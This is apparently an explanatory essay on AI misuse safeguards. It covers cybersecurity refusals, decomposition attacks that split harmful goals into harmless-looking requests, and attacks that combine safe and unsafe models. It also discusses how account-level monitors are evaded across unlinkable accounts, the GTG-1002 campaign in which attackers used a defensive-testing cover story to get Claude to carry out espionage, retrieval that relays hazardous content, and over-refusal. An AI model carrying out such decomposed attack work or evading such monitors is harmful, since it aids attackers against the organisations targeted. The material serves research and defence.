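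OpenAI said shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it had trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably. OpenAI also uses information from outside the request. It can make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so that the model refuses a wider range of their dual-use requests. Two people could then send the same specification for the nightly copying program and receive different answers. This is sensible because the specification doesn't show what the program is for, but the answer then depends on the flagging system, which can also make mistakes about people.

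A model's task is easier when it is told what it is allowed to do. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, in an exercise that included a service outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model left that service alone in 99.93 percent of tests, and in every test when it also had the safety instructions used in deployment. This is strong evidence that the model stays within a stated scope, but it doesn't show that the model would notice when a user lies about having permission.

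### Do refusals hamper defenders?

Many security professionals write attack code for a living. A tester may have to exploit a flaw to find out whether it is dangerous, and the people who fix it need to see how the attack works. A model that refuses anything resembling an attack will refuse much of this work. Young and Moody also argue that security depends on open discussion of vulnerabilities and attack techniques, and that broad refusals could damage education, research and defence.

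OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them, and the model contributed proposed patches. The researchers also used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which would have been impossible with a model that refused to write exploits.

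OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even where Astra didn't refuse. Defenders who have only Astra, the general model, therefore have some requests refused and get worse results on many others. These comparisons come from the company that offers both models, and they show the benefit of access to GPT-6 Cyber more directly than the harm from refusals. To measure that harm, researchers would need to record how often refusals delay real security work or leave a flaw undiscovered.

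Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that Fable's classifiers will keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses, and describes this as a deliberate precaution given how capable the model is. Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards still intervene more often than those of Opus 5.

Some security researchers go further and argue that the limits on Daybreak Blue, the part of OpenAI's security programme meant for defenders, favour attackers. They say attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the safeguards removed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays this complaint from TechCrunch's reporting.

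The complaint is strongest where the open model is good enough for the attack. A commercial model's refusal then prevents little harm, since attackers lose almost nothing by using the open model instead, and it still slows defenders down. Defenders can in principle run the same open models, but many work for organisations that allow only approved software.

The reply is that the quality of the alternative matters. On ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given vulnerability in a remote target, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent and its predecessor 32.1 percent. If one generation makes that much difference, an attacker without the newest model is at a real disadvantage. Defenders also need time to use what a model finds, because an exploit remains dangerous until users have installed the fix. For now, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to customers it has approved.

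The balance also varies with the kind of software. Defenders often need to scan for vulnerabilities, test exploits and understand malicious code used against them, but they seldom need a new program that locks strangers' files for ransom. A single refusal rate for "malicious code" combines these requests, even though refusing the defensive tasks hinders defenders far more than refusing to write ransomware.

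Refusing to write the nightly copying program would be a poor choice. Nearly everyone who asks for such a tool wants a backup, and the few thieves could find existing software that does the same job. A model can include a visible icon, a log and a simple way to uninstall the program, all of which an administrator would normally want. If the user then asks the model to take these features out, that request is a better reason for suspicion than anything in the original specification.

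## Can a model notice a harmful goal split into harmless parts?

A model can often notice a harmful goal when all its parts appear in one conversation, but usually not when they are spread across several, because it sees only the current one. Researchers call splitting a harmful goal into harmless-looking subtasks "decomposition". Monitoring many requests together helps services detect it, but the monitors tested so far fail against an attacker who keeps opening accounts that nobody can link to each other.

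### Four correct decisions, one harmful result

Suppose someone with a harmful goal needs four pieces of help:

1. Convert a table of measurements into other units.
2. Translate a supplier's catalogue.
3. Explain a term in an equipment manual.
4. Turn a list of durations into a timetable.

The instruction and the supplied content are harmless in all four requests, so a model that judges the content as well as the task still finds nothing wrong. Imagining 1,000 people sending the same request, as Anthropic suggests, doesn't help either. Almost everyone who wants a catalogue translated has an ordinary reason, so the model should translate it, and the same is true of the other three requests. The model is right to help each time, even though its four answers together give one person what they needed for a harmful goal.

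A better classifier of single requests would not change this, because the four requests are harmful only in combination. The service could stop this person by refusing any one of them, but it would then have to refuse everyone else who makes the same request.

### Combining a safe model with an unsafe one

An attacker can also give different parts to different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this on models that are now outdated. A capable model that reliably refused harmful requests did the difficult but harmless work, and a weaker open model did the easy but harmful work. In one experiment, the researchers tried to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw in each of 300 cases. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each program worked and contained the flaw.

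The table shows the percentage of cases that succeeded. The middle column gives the better of two attempts by the weaker model alone, one in a single step and one in stages.

| Weaker model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral (7B) | 24.3 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 25.3 | 31.3 |

Claude 3 Opus refused when used alone, so it never succeeded. In the combined attempts, it wrote only sound code, and the weaker model added the flaw. A developer testing Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 2 separately would have found little to worry about, yet together they succeeded in more than 40% of cases.

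The same thing happens with newer models. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave difficult security exercises to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It solved none of them alone, but it solved between 36.7 and 40 percent when it directed several GPT-5.2 agents, none of which had access to the overall task.

### Measuring what the answers reveal together

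Safety tests usually ask whether any single answer is forbidden. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring how much closer a set of permitted answers brings an attacker to a forbidden one. They call this impermissible information leakage:

*leakage* = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

Here *p*₀ is the probability that the attacker gives to the correct forbidden answer beforehand, and *p*₁ is the probability afterwards. The logarithm measures how far the attacker's belief has moved. Multiplying by *p*₁ gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up nearly certain. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.98 (using natural logarithms). If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, also a ninefold increase, the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still considers the correct answer very unlikely.

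Glukhov and colleagues tested decomposition, which splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking questions, using multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. A small model served as the attacker and questioned a larger one, while a guard model screened both the questions and the answers. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, decomposition had a leakage score of 0.95 on the biology questions, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak. It also triggered fewer flags from the guard model, 0.34 per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. On chemistry, the gap in leakage was smaller (0.48 against 0.32) and could have been chance. The models are now outdated, and answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

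To guarantee safety against this kind of attacker, a service would have to limit the expected leakage over all the questions the attacker may ask. It could do this by withholding answers at random, more often when an answer could leak more in the worst case. But a fact that helps an attacker usually helps other people too, and Glukhov and colleagues prove that any such limit makes the model less useful to innocent users, as refusing to translate the catalogue would.

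### How well splitting works on recent models

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test of how much a well-guarded model helps an attacker who also has a weak, unguarded one. They wanted questions that weak models get wrong, safety-trained models refuse, and strong models without such training can answer. About 1 percent of 4,800 generated questions met all three conditions, which left 50 on biology.

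The table shows the percentage of these questions that attackers answered correctly with help from each of four models from 2025. The last two columns give the results for the most successful jailbreak and the more successful of two decomposition methods.

| Model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
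| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Decomposition made the most difference with GPT-5, which was the hardest to jailbreak. This makes sense, because training a model to resist manipulation does little against questions that aren't manipulative. However, the jump from 1.3 to 50.6 percent overstates the attacker's gain. Refusals count as wrong answers, so GPT-5's direct score is worse than guessing, while the weak model alone does about as well as guessing.

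GPT-5 also answered only 48.3 percent of the smaller questions. About half of the supposedly harmless parts must have looked suspicious enough to refuse, so the parts of a real attack often look less harmless than those in the catalogue example. The attack can still work, because an attacker may not need every part.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) extended the test to agents. Its 253 tasks include data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records, and they split into six steps on average. Leading agents usually refused whole tasks but refused the individual steps much less often.

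Guard models did little better. Three recent ones labelled about 97 percent of the steps harmless when given each step on its own. If flags were independent across steps, a service that stopped a task at the first flagged step would stop about a sixth of six-step tasks.

### Watching a whole account

A monitor can judge a series of requests instead of one. The simplest kind follows a single conversation or user. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lightweight version that tracks where a user's requests are heading over a session.

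In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and asks a language model to judge them together. They scored monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. An off-the-shelf guard model scored 0.60 on single requests taken from split-up harmful goals, and 0.76 after training on examples of the attack. Llama 3 70B scored 0.71 when judging single requests and 0.86 when judging users' histories. Judging histories adds one model call per request, and false alarms rose sharply when harmful requests made up only a small share of a user's history.

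This kind of monitor depends on the service being able to tell which requests come from the same person. An attacker can prevent that by using several accounts. Brown and colleagues (2026) found that a standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught attacks spread across accounts only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

One proposed monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. If a group gathers enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together. Most requests never reach this review, so the monitor adds almost no delay for about 99 percent of traffic.

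The researchers mixed attacks into ordinary traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87 percent of attacks and wrongly refused a request in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75 percent at a similar false-alarm rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8 percent of attacks and the standard monitor caught 55 percent, and each raised false alarms in 1.47 percent of harmless conversations.

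That is a real improvement, but at a rate of 1.47 percent, a large service would still wrongly interrupt 14,700 conversations in every million. Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Catching an attack also doesn't undo the help the attacker received before the first refusal, although the new monitor tended to intervene earlier.

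### When nobody can link the accounts

In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor that does not use information about who sent each request. It compares the apparent purpose of each request with the purposes of earlier requests from all users. They report that it detected more than 76 percent of harmful goals while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests.

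Four months later, the same lead author published a much more pessimistic result in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset contains 91 programming tasks that models refuse and 11,393 innocent requests for the functions those tasks need. In the *TwinGate* tests, the harmless requests came mostly from general collections of instructions, so a monitor could do well by recognising suspicious subjects. In the newer test, innocent users asked for the same functions as the attacker.

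The researchers allowed each monitor to refuse at most 1 percent of these innocent requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. Within those limits, attackers still succeeded 97.6 percent of the time against the best monitor, an adapted version of the 2025 sequential monitor. The adapted cross-account monitor and *TwinGate* stopped no attacks. On kinds of task new to the monitors, every monitor that stayed within the limits failed completely once attackers could make a second attempt.

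Three idealised monitors show what was missing. All of them know exactly which function each request provides.

| How the monitor groups requests | Attacks that succeed (%) | Innocent requests for the same functions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All users together | 0 | 22.3 |
| Each visible account separately | 100 | 0 |
| By who will really combine the answers | 0 | 0 |

Understanding the requests perfectly isn't enough, because the monitor also needs to know who will put the answers together. Sun and colleagues express the cost in a formula for the case where the attacker makes one attempt and looks like any other user:

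*lowest possible success rate* = max(0, 1 − *B* / *D*)

For a single harmful goal, *D* is the number of innocent requests for the goal's least requested part, and *B* is the average number of innocent requests the service is willing to refuse. In the earlier example, suppose 500 other people want the catalogue translated and thousands want each of the other three things. A service that refuses all 500 stops the attacker, but if it refuses only 50 on average, the attacker still has at least a 90 percent chance of success.

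A monitor can do better when accounts reliably identify returning innocent users, because it can then treat newcomers with more suspicion. In the best case, an ideal monitor stopped every one-attempt attack while refusing only 0.8 percent of innocent requests, compared with 17.5 percent when everyone looked new. The advantage mostly disappeared when attackers could try many times, so a service would also have to make it harder to open new accounts or make repeated attempts. Identity checks and payments could do this, but they would reduce privacy and exclude some legitimate users.

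These experiments use synthetic tasks and constructed traffic, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how often innocent users ask for the same things as attackers. If few do, monitoring should work better than these results suggest. An attacker who divides the work between providers is even harder to detect, because each company sees only its own share of the requests. None of the companies can see what the attacker does with a model on their own computer, like the weaker models in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

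### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a real-world campaign that split a harmful goal into harmless parts. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and then investigated it.

*Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes a campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to the summary, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It led Claude to treat the work as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation on its own.

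Brown and colleagues (2026) recount that the attackers used separate software to divide the operation into small tasks for Claude Code. Each task looked like routine defensive work, and Anthropic recognised the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. It then banned the accounts, told the affected organisations, and added classifiers to detect similar misuse, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

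The attackers combined decomposition with a cover story about defensive testing, which they would not have needed if every task had looked completely innocent. The story exploited the dual-use problem, since Claude could not check who had given permission. Splitting the work then hid the overall pattern that might have contradicted the story.

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which holds the records, and later summaries repeat its account without independent verification. The figure of 80 to 90 percent needs particular caution because it could refer to a share of the operation's actions, working time or decisions. Attackers who choose the targets and approve a few critical steps may account for a small share of the actions but a large share of the decisions. The exact figure doesn't affect the claim that matters most here, that the model did harmful work in pieces it treated as legitimate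 testing.

### Do people who can split a task still need the model?

Someone who can divide a harmful project into the right parts already understands it well. They could probably do many of the parts alone or find them elsewhere, while a beginner wouldn't know what to ask for. If so, decomposition mostly benefits people who need little help from the model.

Jones and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that an attacker who can already produce the harmful result gains nothing from combining models, and that the danger is greatest when attackers want to automate the work or when models can do things people can't. Their results fit a version of the objection. Adding Claude 3 Opus raised the success rate by only 4 points for the 13B Llama 2, which was too weak to make use of the help, and by 6 points for Mixtral, which did best of the weaker models on its own. The largest Llama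 2 gained 39 points. Moderately capable attackers may therefore gain the most, although results from five old models can't establish a general rule.

The objection also assumes that the attacker has to split the question. In the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, a weak model did this, even though it answered the full questions little better than chance. Further training on harmless questions made it better at splitting without giving it the missing knowledge, so splitting a question is evidently easier than answering it.

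Splitting a harmful task into parts that work together is still difficult. When Sun and colleagues built their collection, a local model divided 491 tasks that it couldn't complete itself, with one attempt at each. Only 262 of the divisions led to a working program. In the rest, some of the parts failed or didn't fit together. The attacker could discover this by running the program, but someone attempting a physical project would often have no quick and safe way to find out that a part was wrong. This difficulty is therefore a greater obstacle for physical projects than for software.

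Some people split a harmful project into separate questions without meaning to. Brown and colleagues describe how the attacker in the January 2025 Las Vegas vehicle bombing asked ChatGPT several separate practical questions beforehand but did not ask directly how to build a bomb. He may not have been hiding anything, since people normally work on a project one question at a time. The case doesn't show how much the answers helped him.

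Each answer is less valuable to a skilled attacker, but the model can still save them time. GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group, presumably had people who could break into networks, yet it used Claude. If Anthropic's account is roughly right, the model let a small number of people pursue about 30 targets at once.

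## Do models pass on hazardous material found in retrieved documents and tool outputs?

Models often pass on hazardous material that they retrieve. In recent tests, small open models answered harmful questions far more often when a retrieved document contained the answer. Even a harmless document, if relevant, can make a model more likely to answer a harmful question, and some of the harmful details then come from the model. Most of the evidence concerns openly harmful questions, so it doesn't show what happens when an innocent question leads a model to retrieve a dangerous page.

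In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever searches a collection for passages that match the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. With a search agent, the model decides whether to search, writes the search terms, reads the results, and may search again before it answers. In both cases, the user may supply only a question, and the text the model works on comes from elsewhere.

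### Obeying a page and relaying it

A retrieved page can cause two separate problems. It may contain hidden instructions, such as an order to send the user's files to a stranger. This is called prompt injection, and the user is the victim if the model obeys. The page may also contain hazardous information that the user asked about. Only this second problem resembles translating a weapons document, because the user gets what they wanted and the danger is to other people.

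OpenAI's rule against following instructions in tool outputs addresses only prompt injection, not whether a model may repeat a page's contents. The rule applies to both documents the user quotes and pages the model finds, but the transformation exception covers only material from the user.

Some tests of search agents concern a third problem, content that misleads the user. This differs from hazardous information, which is often most dangerous when accurate. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that most search agents accepted unreliable results and passed them on. *ScamWorld* (2026) gives agents ordinary tasks that lead them to fraudulent websites.

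### Can safe documents lead to unsafe answers?

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. A guard model labelled the answers. Two models labelled the paragraphs, and the researchers counted a set as unsafe only if both models judged at least one of its paragraphs unsafe. By that standard, 94.7 percent of the sets were safe.

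The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from six of the models. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates do not describe current ones.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma (7B) | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
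| Mistral (7B, v0.2) | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |

Unsafe documents were the most likely to lead to unsafe answers, but they were rare. About 82 percent of the smaller Llama 3's unsafe answers followed documents that the judges considered safe. Gemma's low rates of unsafe answers are misleading because it used documents poorly and refused 22 percent of a set of harmless questions.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two causes. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning an account of how police track vehicles into advice on avoiding pursuit. At other times it added its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. The study's 16 risk categories include both tailored financial advice and malicious software, so many of the unsafe answers may have been much less serious than weapons instructions.

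In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents more closely. They gave 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia to five small open models, three of them from 2024. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | On topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
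| Ministral 3 (8B) | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |

Accuracy is useful here because a correct answer shows that the model gave the user the information. Every model answered correctly much more often when its documents contained the answer. The low scores with random documents are weaker evidence of caution, since models often declined only because the documents didn't contain the answer.

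Indira Saravanan and Fraser also used three guard models to classify the answers as harmful or not. On-topic documents without the answer clearly raised the harmful response rate only for Qwen2.5. Phi-4's rate rose slightly, and the other three models stayed near or below their rates without documents. This limits what we can conclude from the earlier study. The difference between the studies may come partly from the questions. Each question here had a specific answer in one article, and a model often could not answer without that article. A model can supply more of the details itself when the question is broader.

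### A warning can make the answer worse

The user may also give the model a web address. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages. The pages ranged from warnings against the requested act to material that directly enabled it. They tested eight small open models, mostly from 2024, and had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full harmful compliance).

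| Page the model fetched | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Off topic | 1.72 |
| On topic, opposes the act | 2.25 |
| On topic, neutral | 2.71 |
| On topic, enables the act | 2.91 |

Across all on-topic pages, the share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7 to 47.1 percent. Even pages that argued against the act raised the average score in seven of the eight models. In one case, a page about evacuating a building and reporting incidents led a model to write a bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page.

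Nawal and colleagues looked in the page for the harmful details these answers contained and often could not find them. When they masked the words specific to the subject, the model went back to refusing. They think a relevant page leads the model to recall related knowledge, whatever the page's attitude to the act, which would also explain why off-topic pages had no such effect.

Fetching a page seems to matter too, though less than the page's subject. The average score was 2.66 when the model fetched the pages and 2.47 when the researchers pasted the same pages into the prompt. It was 2.44 when the model fetched the page first and received the harmful request afterwards. A model that has already begun to carry out a request may be less likely to refuse it.

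The effect was much smaller in most of the commercial models tested. Opposing pages raised scores by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. None of these is a current flagship model.

### Giving the model control of the search

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with and without the ability to search Wikipedia or the web. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, refused 96 percent of one set of harmful requests without retrieval and 85 to 89 percent with it. On a harder set, its refusal rate fell from 75 percent to between 57 and 68 percent. Retrieval didn't make answers to harmless requests less safe.

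Yu and colleagues found that one retrieved document was enough to lower refusals in a small Llama model, and that further documents made little difference. They conclude that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the model retrieves. That conclusion seems too strong, because off-topic pages did not increase harm in later work by Nawal and colleagues.

A model that controls its own search can be safer than one that always receives documents, because it can choose not to search. A different paper called *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements on 313 harmful requests. The table shows what percentage of answers from three 2024 models were harmful.

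| System | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Qwen2.5 (14B) | Mistral-NeMo (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 14.3 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| Retrieval every time | 51.0 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Search agent | 27.3 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

The larger Qwen model was about as safe with search as without it, so search doesn't always do damage.

Training a model to search better has mixed effects on safety. With one training method, the smaller Qwen agent's harmful response rate rose from 27.3 to 36.3 percent, but with another it fell to 20.0 percent. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found that search-trained models normally refused about as firmly as before. Qwen scored 92.5 out of 100, compared with 91.8 before the training. But when the models were made to search before they could refuse, they sent a series of harmful queries that closely followed the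 user's request. The training had rewarded them for finding correct answers, and searching for the question as worded is often a good way to find one.

When Zhan and colleagues removed unsafe documents from the search-trained Qwen agent's results, its harmful response rate fell only from 36.3 to 35.2 percent. The rate should have fallen much more if the agent had mainly been copying dangerous passages.

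### What if the question is harmless?

In all these experiments, the model could have refused based on the question alone. The weapons document is a harder case because the user may ask only for a summary of a page, and the model can detect the danger only when it reads the page. Research on browsing agents still focuses on harmful requests. Both *ScamWorld* and *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) cite earlier findings that agents may carry out requests that the same models refuse in conversation. *Tool Specifications Matter* notes that it is unclear which part of an agent's context causes this.

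*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) comes closer to testing summarization. It gives an agent the same web address with either a harmful request or a request to summarize the page. The paper describes harm scores for answers to the harmful request. Researchers would have to score the summaries too to measure how much dangerous material they pass on.

Nawal and colleagues made a similar comparison with a guard model, Llama Guard 3, which saw the request and the page together. It blocked 86.1 percent of the pairs when the request was harmful, but 35.0 percent when the request was to summarize the same pages. The researchers consider the drop a weakness because dangerous pages get through. But some of the pages warn against the harmful act, and blocking their summaries would be over-refusal. The overall rate doesn't show how many of the blocked summaries would have been harmful.

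### Who supplied the text?

A user who pastes in a document has already found it. With a search agent, the user may supply only a question, and the model writes the search terms, picks passages from the results and combines them into an answer. The user may never have seen the sources or known what to look for.

OpenAI's transformation exception therefore doesn't fit a search agent's answer, because the user didn't directly provide the text. The reason behind the exception is also weaker here, because being able to find a page is different from already having it, especially if finding it takes skill.

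In a company's internal RAG system, the company chooses the documents, the retriever selects the passages, and the employee asking the question may not have permission to read either. The model may be unable to tell who supplied what. OpenAI describes the "user" role as covering both user input and other data for the model, so an application can put retrieved passages in the user's message. A search tool would return the same passages in a tool message. Whether the passages look user-provided can depend on the application's design.

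### Is the model just a search engine?

One view is that the model adds little, because a search engine would return the same pages. Indira Saravanan and Fraser use a version of this argument to justify publishing their harmful questions and answers. They say the material comes from Wikipedia, so their dataset doesn't make it meaningfully easier to reach.

Nawal and colleagues were more cautious with their own collection of public pages, partly because it includes pages that directly enable harmful acts. They share the list of addresses only with identified researchers who accept conditions, because an open list could help others gather the pages again. Their decision also implies that a well-chosen collection of pages can be dangerous even when each page is already public.

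There is some evidence that selecting passages can itself help someone looking for harmful information. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, hid 520 harmful passages among ordinary Wikipedia text and tested six retrievers. The best one ranked the matching harmful passage first for 61 percent of harmful queries. Two of the retrievers were built from safety-trained language models, but that training had little effect on which passages they chose.

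In another test, the researchers used ten passages for each of 50 harmful goals, with each passage describing a different approach. When a query included constraints, such as the materials available, one retriever placed the matching passage at an average rank of about 2, so it could find instructions suited to someone's circumstances as well as to the general subject. A language model wrote all the harmful passages, and retrievers may match such text more easily than real web pages.

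The search-engine argument works best when a user names a public page and the model only summarizes it. It is weaker when the model chooses and combines several sources, and it fails for details the model adds from memory, since no search result contained them. If a user asks a search agent how to make a weapon, the model should treat the request as it would without search, because the user has supplied no content to transform.

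When the user's question is harmless, the model can do better than refuse. Suppose a journalist asks for background on an armed group, and one of the search results is the weapons document. Unlike a court translation, a search answer doesn't have to be complete, so the model can report that the group circulated such a document and leave out the steps. It should mention the omission so that the journalist knows to check the source if the details matter.

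## Can models tell using harmful language from mentioning it?

Language models can often tell a slur used as an insult from one quoted in order to condemn it, but their mistakes can silence people who object to hate. The most direct evidence comes from models that are now outdated, and newer tests measure related skills instead. Weapons instructions work just as well when quoted, so even a model that never confused use with mention would need another way to judge them.

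### Using words and mentioning them

The sentence "London is crowded" uses the word "London" to talk about a city, while "'London' has six letters" mentions the word to say something about it. Philosophers call this the use–mention distinction, the difference between using words to do something and quoting or discussing them. The philosopher Donald Davidson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remembered learning about quotation together with a "stern sermon" against confusing the two.

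The distinction also applies to whole statements that a writer attributes to someone else. A woman who posts online that a stranger called her a slur, and that nobody should use the word, isn't insulting anyone, even though her post repeats it. A man who copies a threat he received into a police report isn't threatening anyone either. The police need the exact wording, so a model that softened the threat while correcting his grammar would damage the evidence. A history teacher can reproduce a propaganda poster to show pupils how it worked without endorsing it.

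Translation is often close to mention, since a court translator passes on a speaker's words without adopting them.

### Why quoted instructions are different

Expressive harm is harm that words do by conveying an attitude or intention towards someone, such as contempt or a threat. An information hazard does harm through what the reader learns to do. The use–mention distinction suits the first much better than the second, for these reasons:

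1. An insult harms its target mainly by expressing the speaker's contempt, and a threat by expressing an intention to hurt.
2. Someone who quotes the words in order to condemn or report them doesn't express that contempt or intention.
3. The quotation therefore lacks the main source of the harm.
4. Instructions for making a weapon do harm when a reader follows them successfully.
5. Whether they work depends on the steps, materials and quantities, not on whether the person presenting them approves.
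6. A quotation that keeps those details is about as dangerous as the original, even if a condemnation follows it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is consistent with this argument. When the model supplies the words, quoting propaganda can be acceptable if the model is criticizing it, but giving a detailed drug recipe is not acceptable even for a historical purpose.

Mentioning harmful language can still do harm. Some people find a slur painful to read even in a quotation. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) note that mentioning certain slurs is controversial, especially when a milder substitute is available. They also warn that people can hide their real intention behind a mention. Someone who keeps sending a colleague "examples" of racist jokes is harassing them, even if the jokes are in quotation marks. Propaganda can also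 persuade a reader who ignores the commentary around it.

Many mentions of dangerous information are harmless because they leave out the details. A journalist can report that a group circulated weapons instructions without including any of them. When a writer does include instructions, the writer's comments can make them more useful, even if those comments are critical. If an expert quotes a recipe and adds that it works, readers have more reason to trust it, and if the expert explains why it fails, the explanation may help readers fix it.

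False claims about health fall between the two kinds of harm. They do damage when people believe them, and a correction that quotes the claim gives people a reason not to believe it. Unlike a condemnation added to a working recipe, the correction makes harm less likely, though only if people read it.

### When models mistake counterspeech for hate

Counterspeech challenges hateful or misleading statements, and often has to repeat parts of them. Gligorić and colleagues paired hateful statements with replies written by experts, and false claims about COVID-19 vaccines with corrections. The longest run of words shared by a reply and the original statement averaged about three and a half words.

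The researchers gave models two tasks. The first was to decide whether a text used or mentioned the harmful language. The second was to decide whether the text was hate speech or misinformation, as a moderation system would. The table shows the error rates (%) of two models that are now outdated.

| Error | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to hate taken for use | 6.8 | 20.0 |
| Hateful statement taken for mention | 20.0 | 4.4 |
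| Correction taken for use | 8.1 | 23.4 |
| False claim taken for mention | 49.8 | 3.9 |
| Reply to hate labelled hate speech | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Correction labelled misinformation | 22.1 | 10.2 |

GPT-4 was better overall, but it mistook more than a fifth of the replies and corrections for uses of harmful language. A platform that deleted whatever GPT-4 labelled as hate or misinformation would have removed roughly one in ten of these replies and corrections. Perspective, then a widely used moderation tool, labelled 20 percent of the replies to hate as toxic.

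The two kinds of error tended to occur together. GPT-4 gave the wrong harm label to 15.8 percent of the replies and corrections it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5 percent of those it had correctly identified as mention. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that mistaking mention for use leads to the wrong harm label. That is plausible, but some texts may cause both errors because they are harder to understand.

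Errors also depended on the group under discussion. GPT-4 labelled 12.2 percent of replies defending Jewish people as hate speech, but only 1.2 percent of those defending women. In the misinformation test, it mislabelled 25 percent of corrections that contained quotation marks and 9.8 percent of those without. The researchers suggest that quotation marks, which should make a mention easier to recognise, coincided with more errors because people use them when repeating more severe language.

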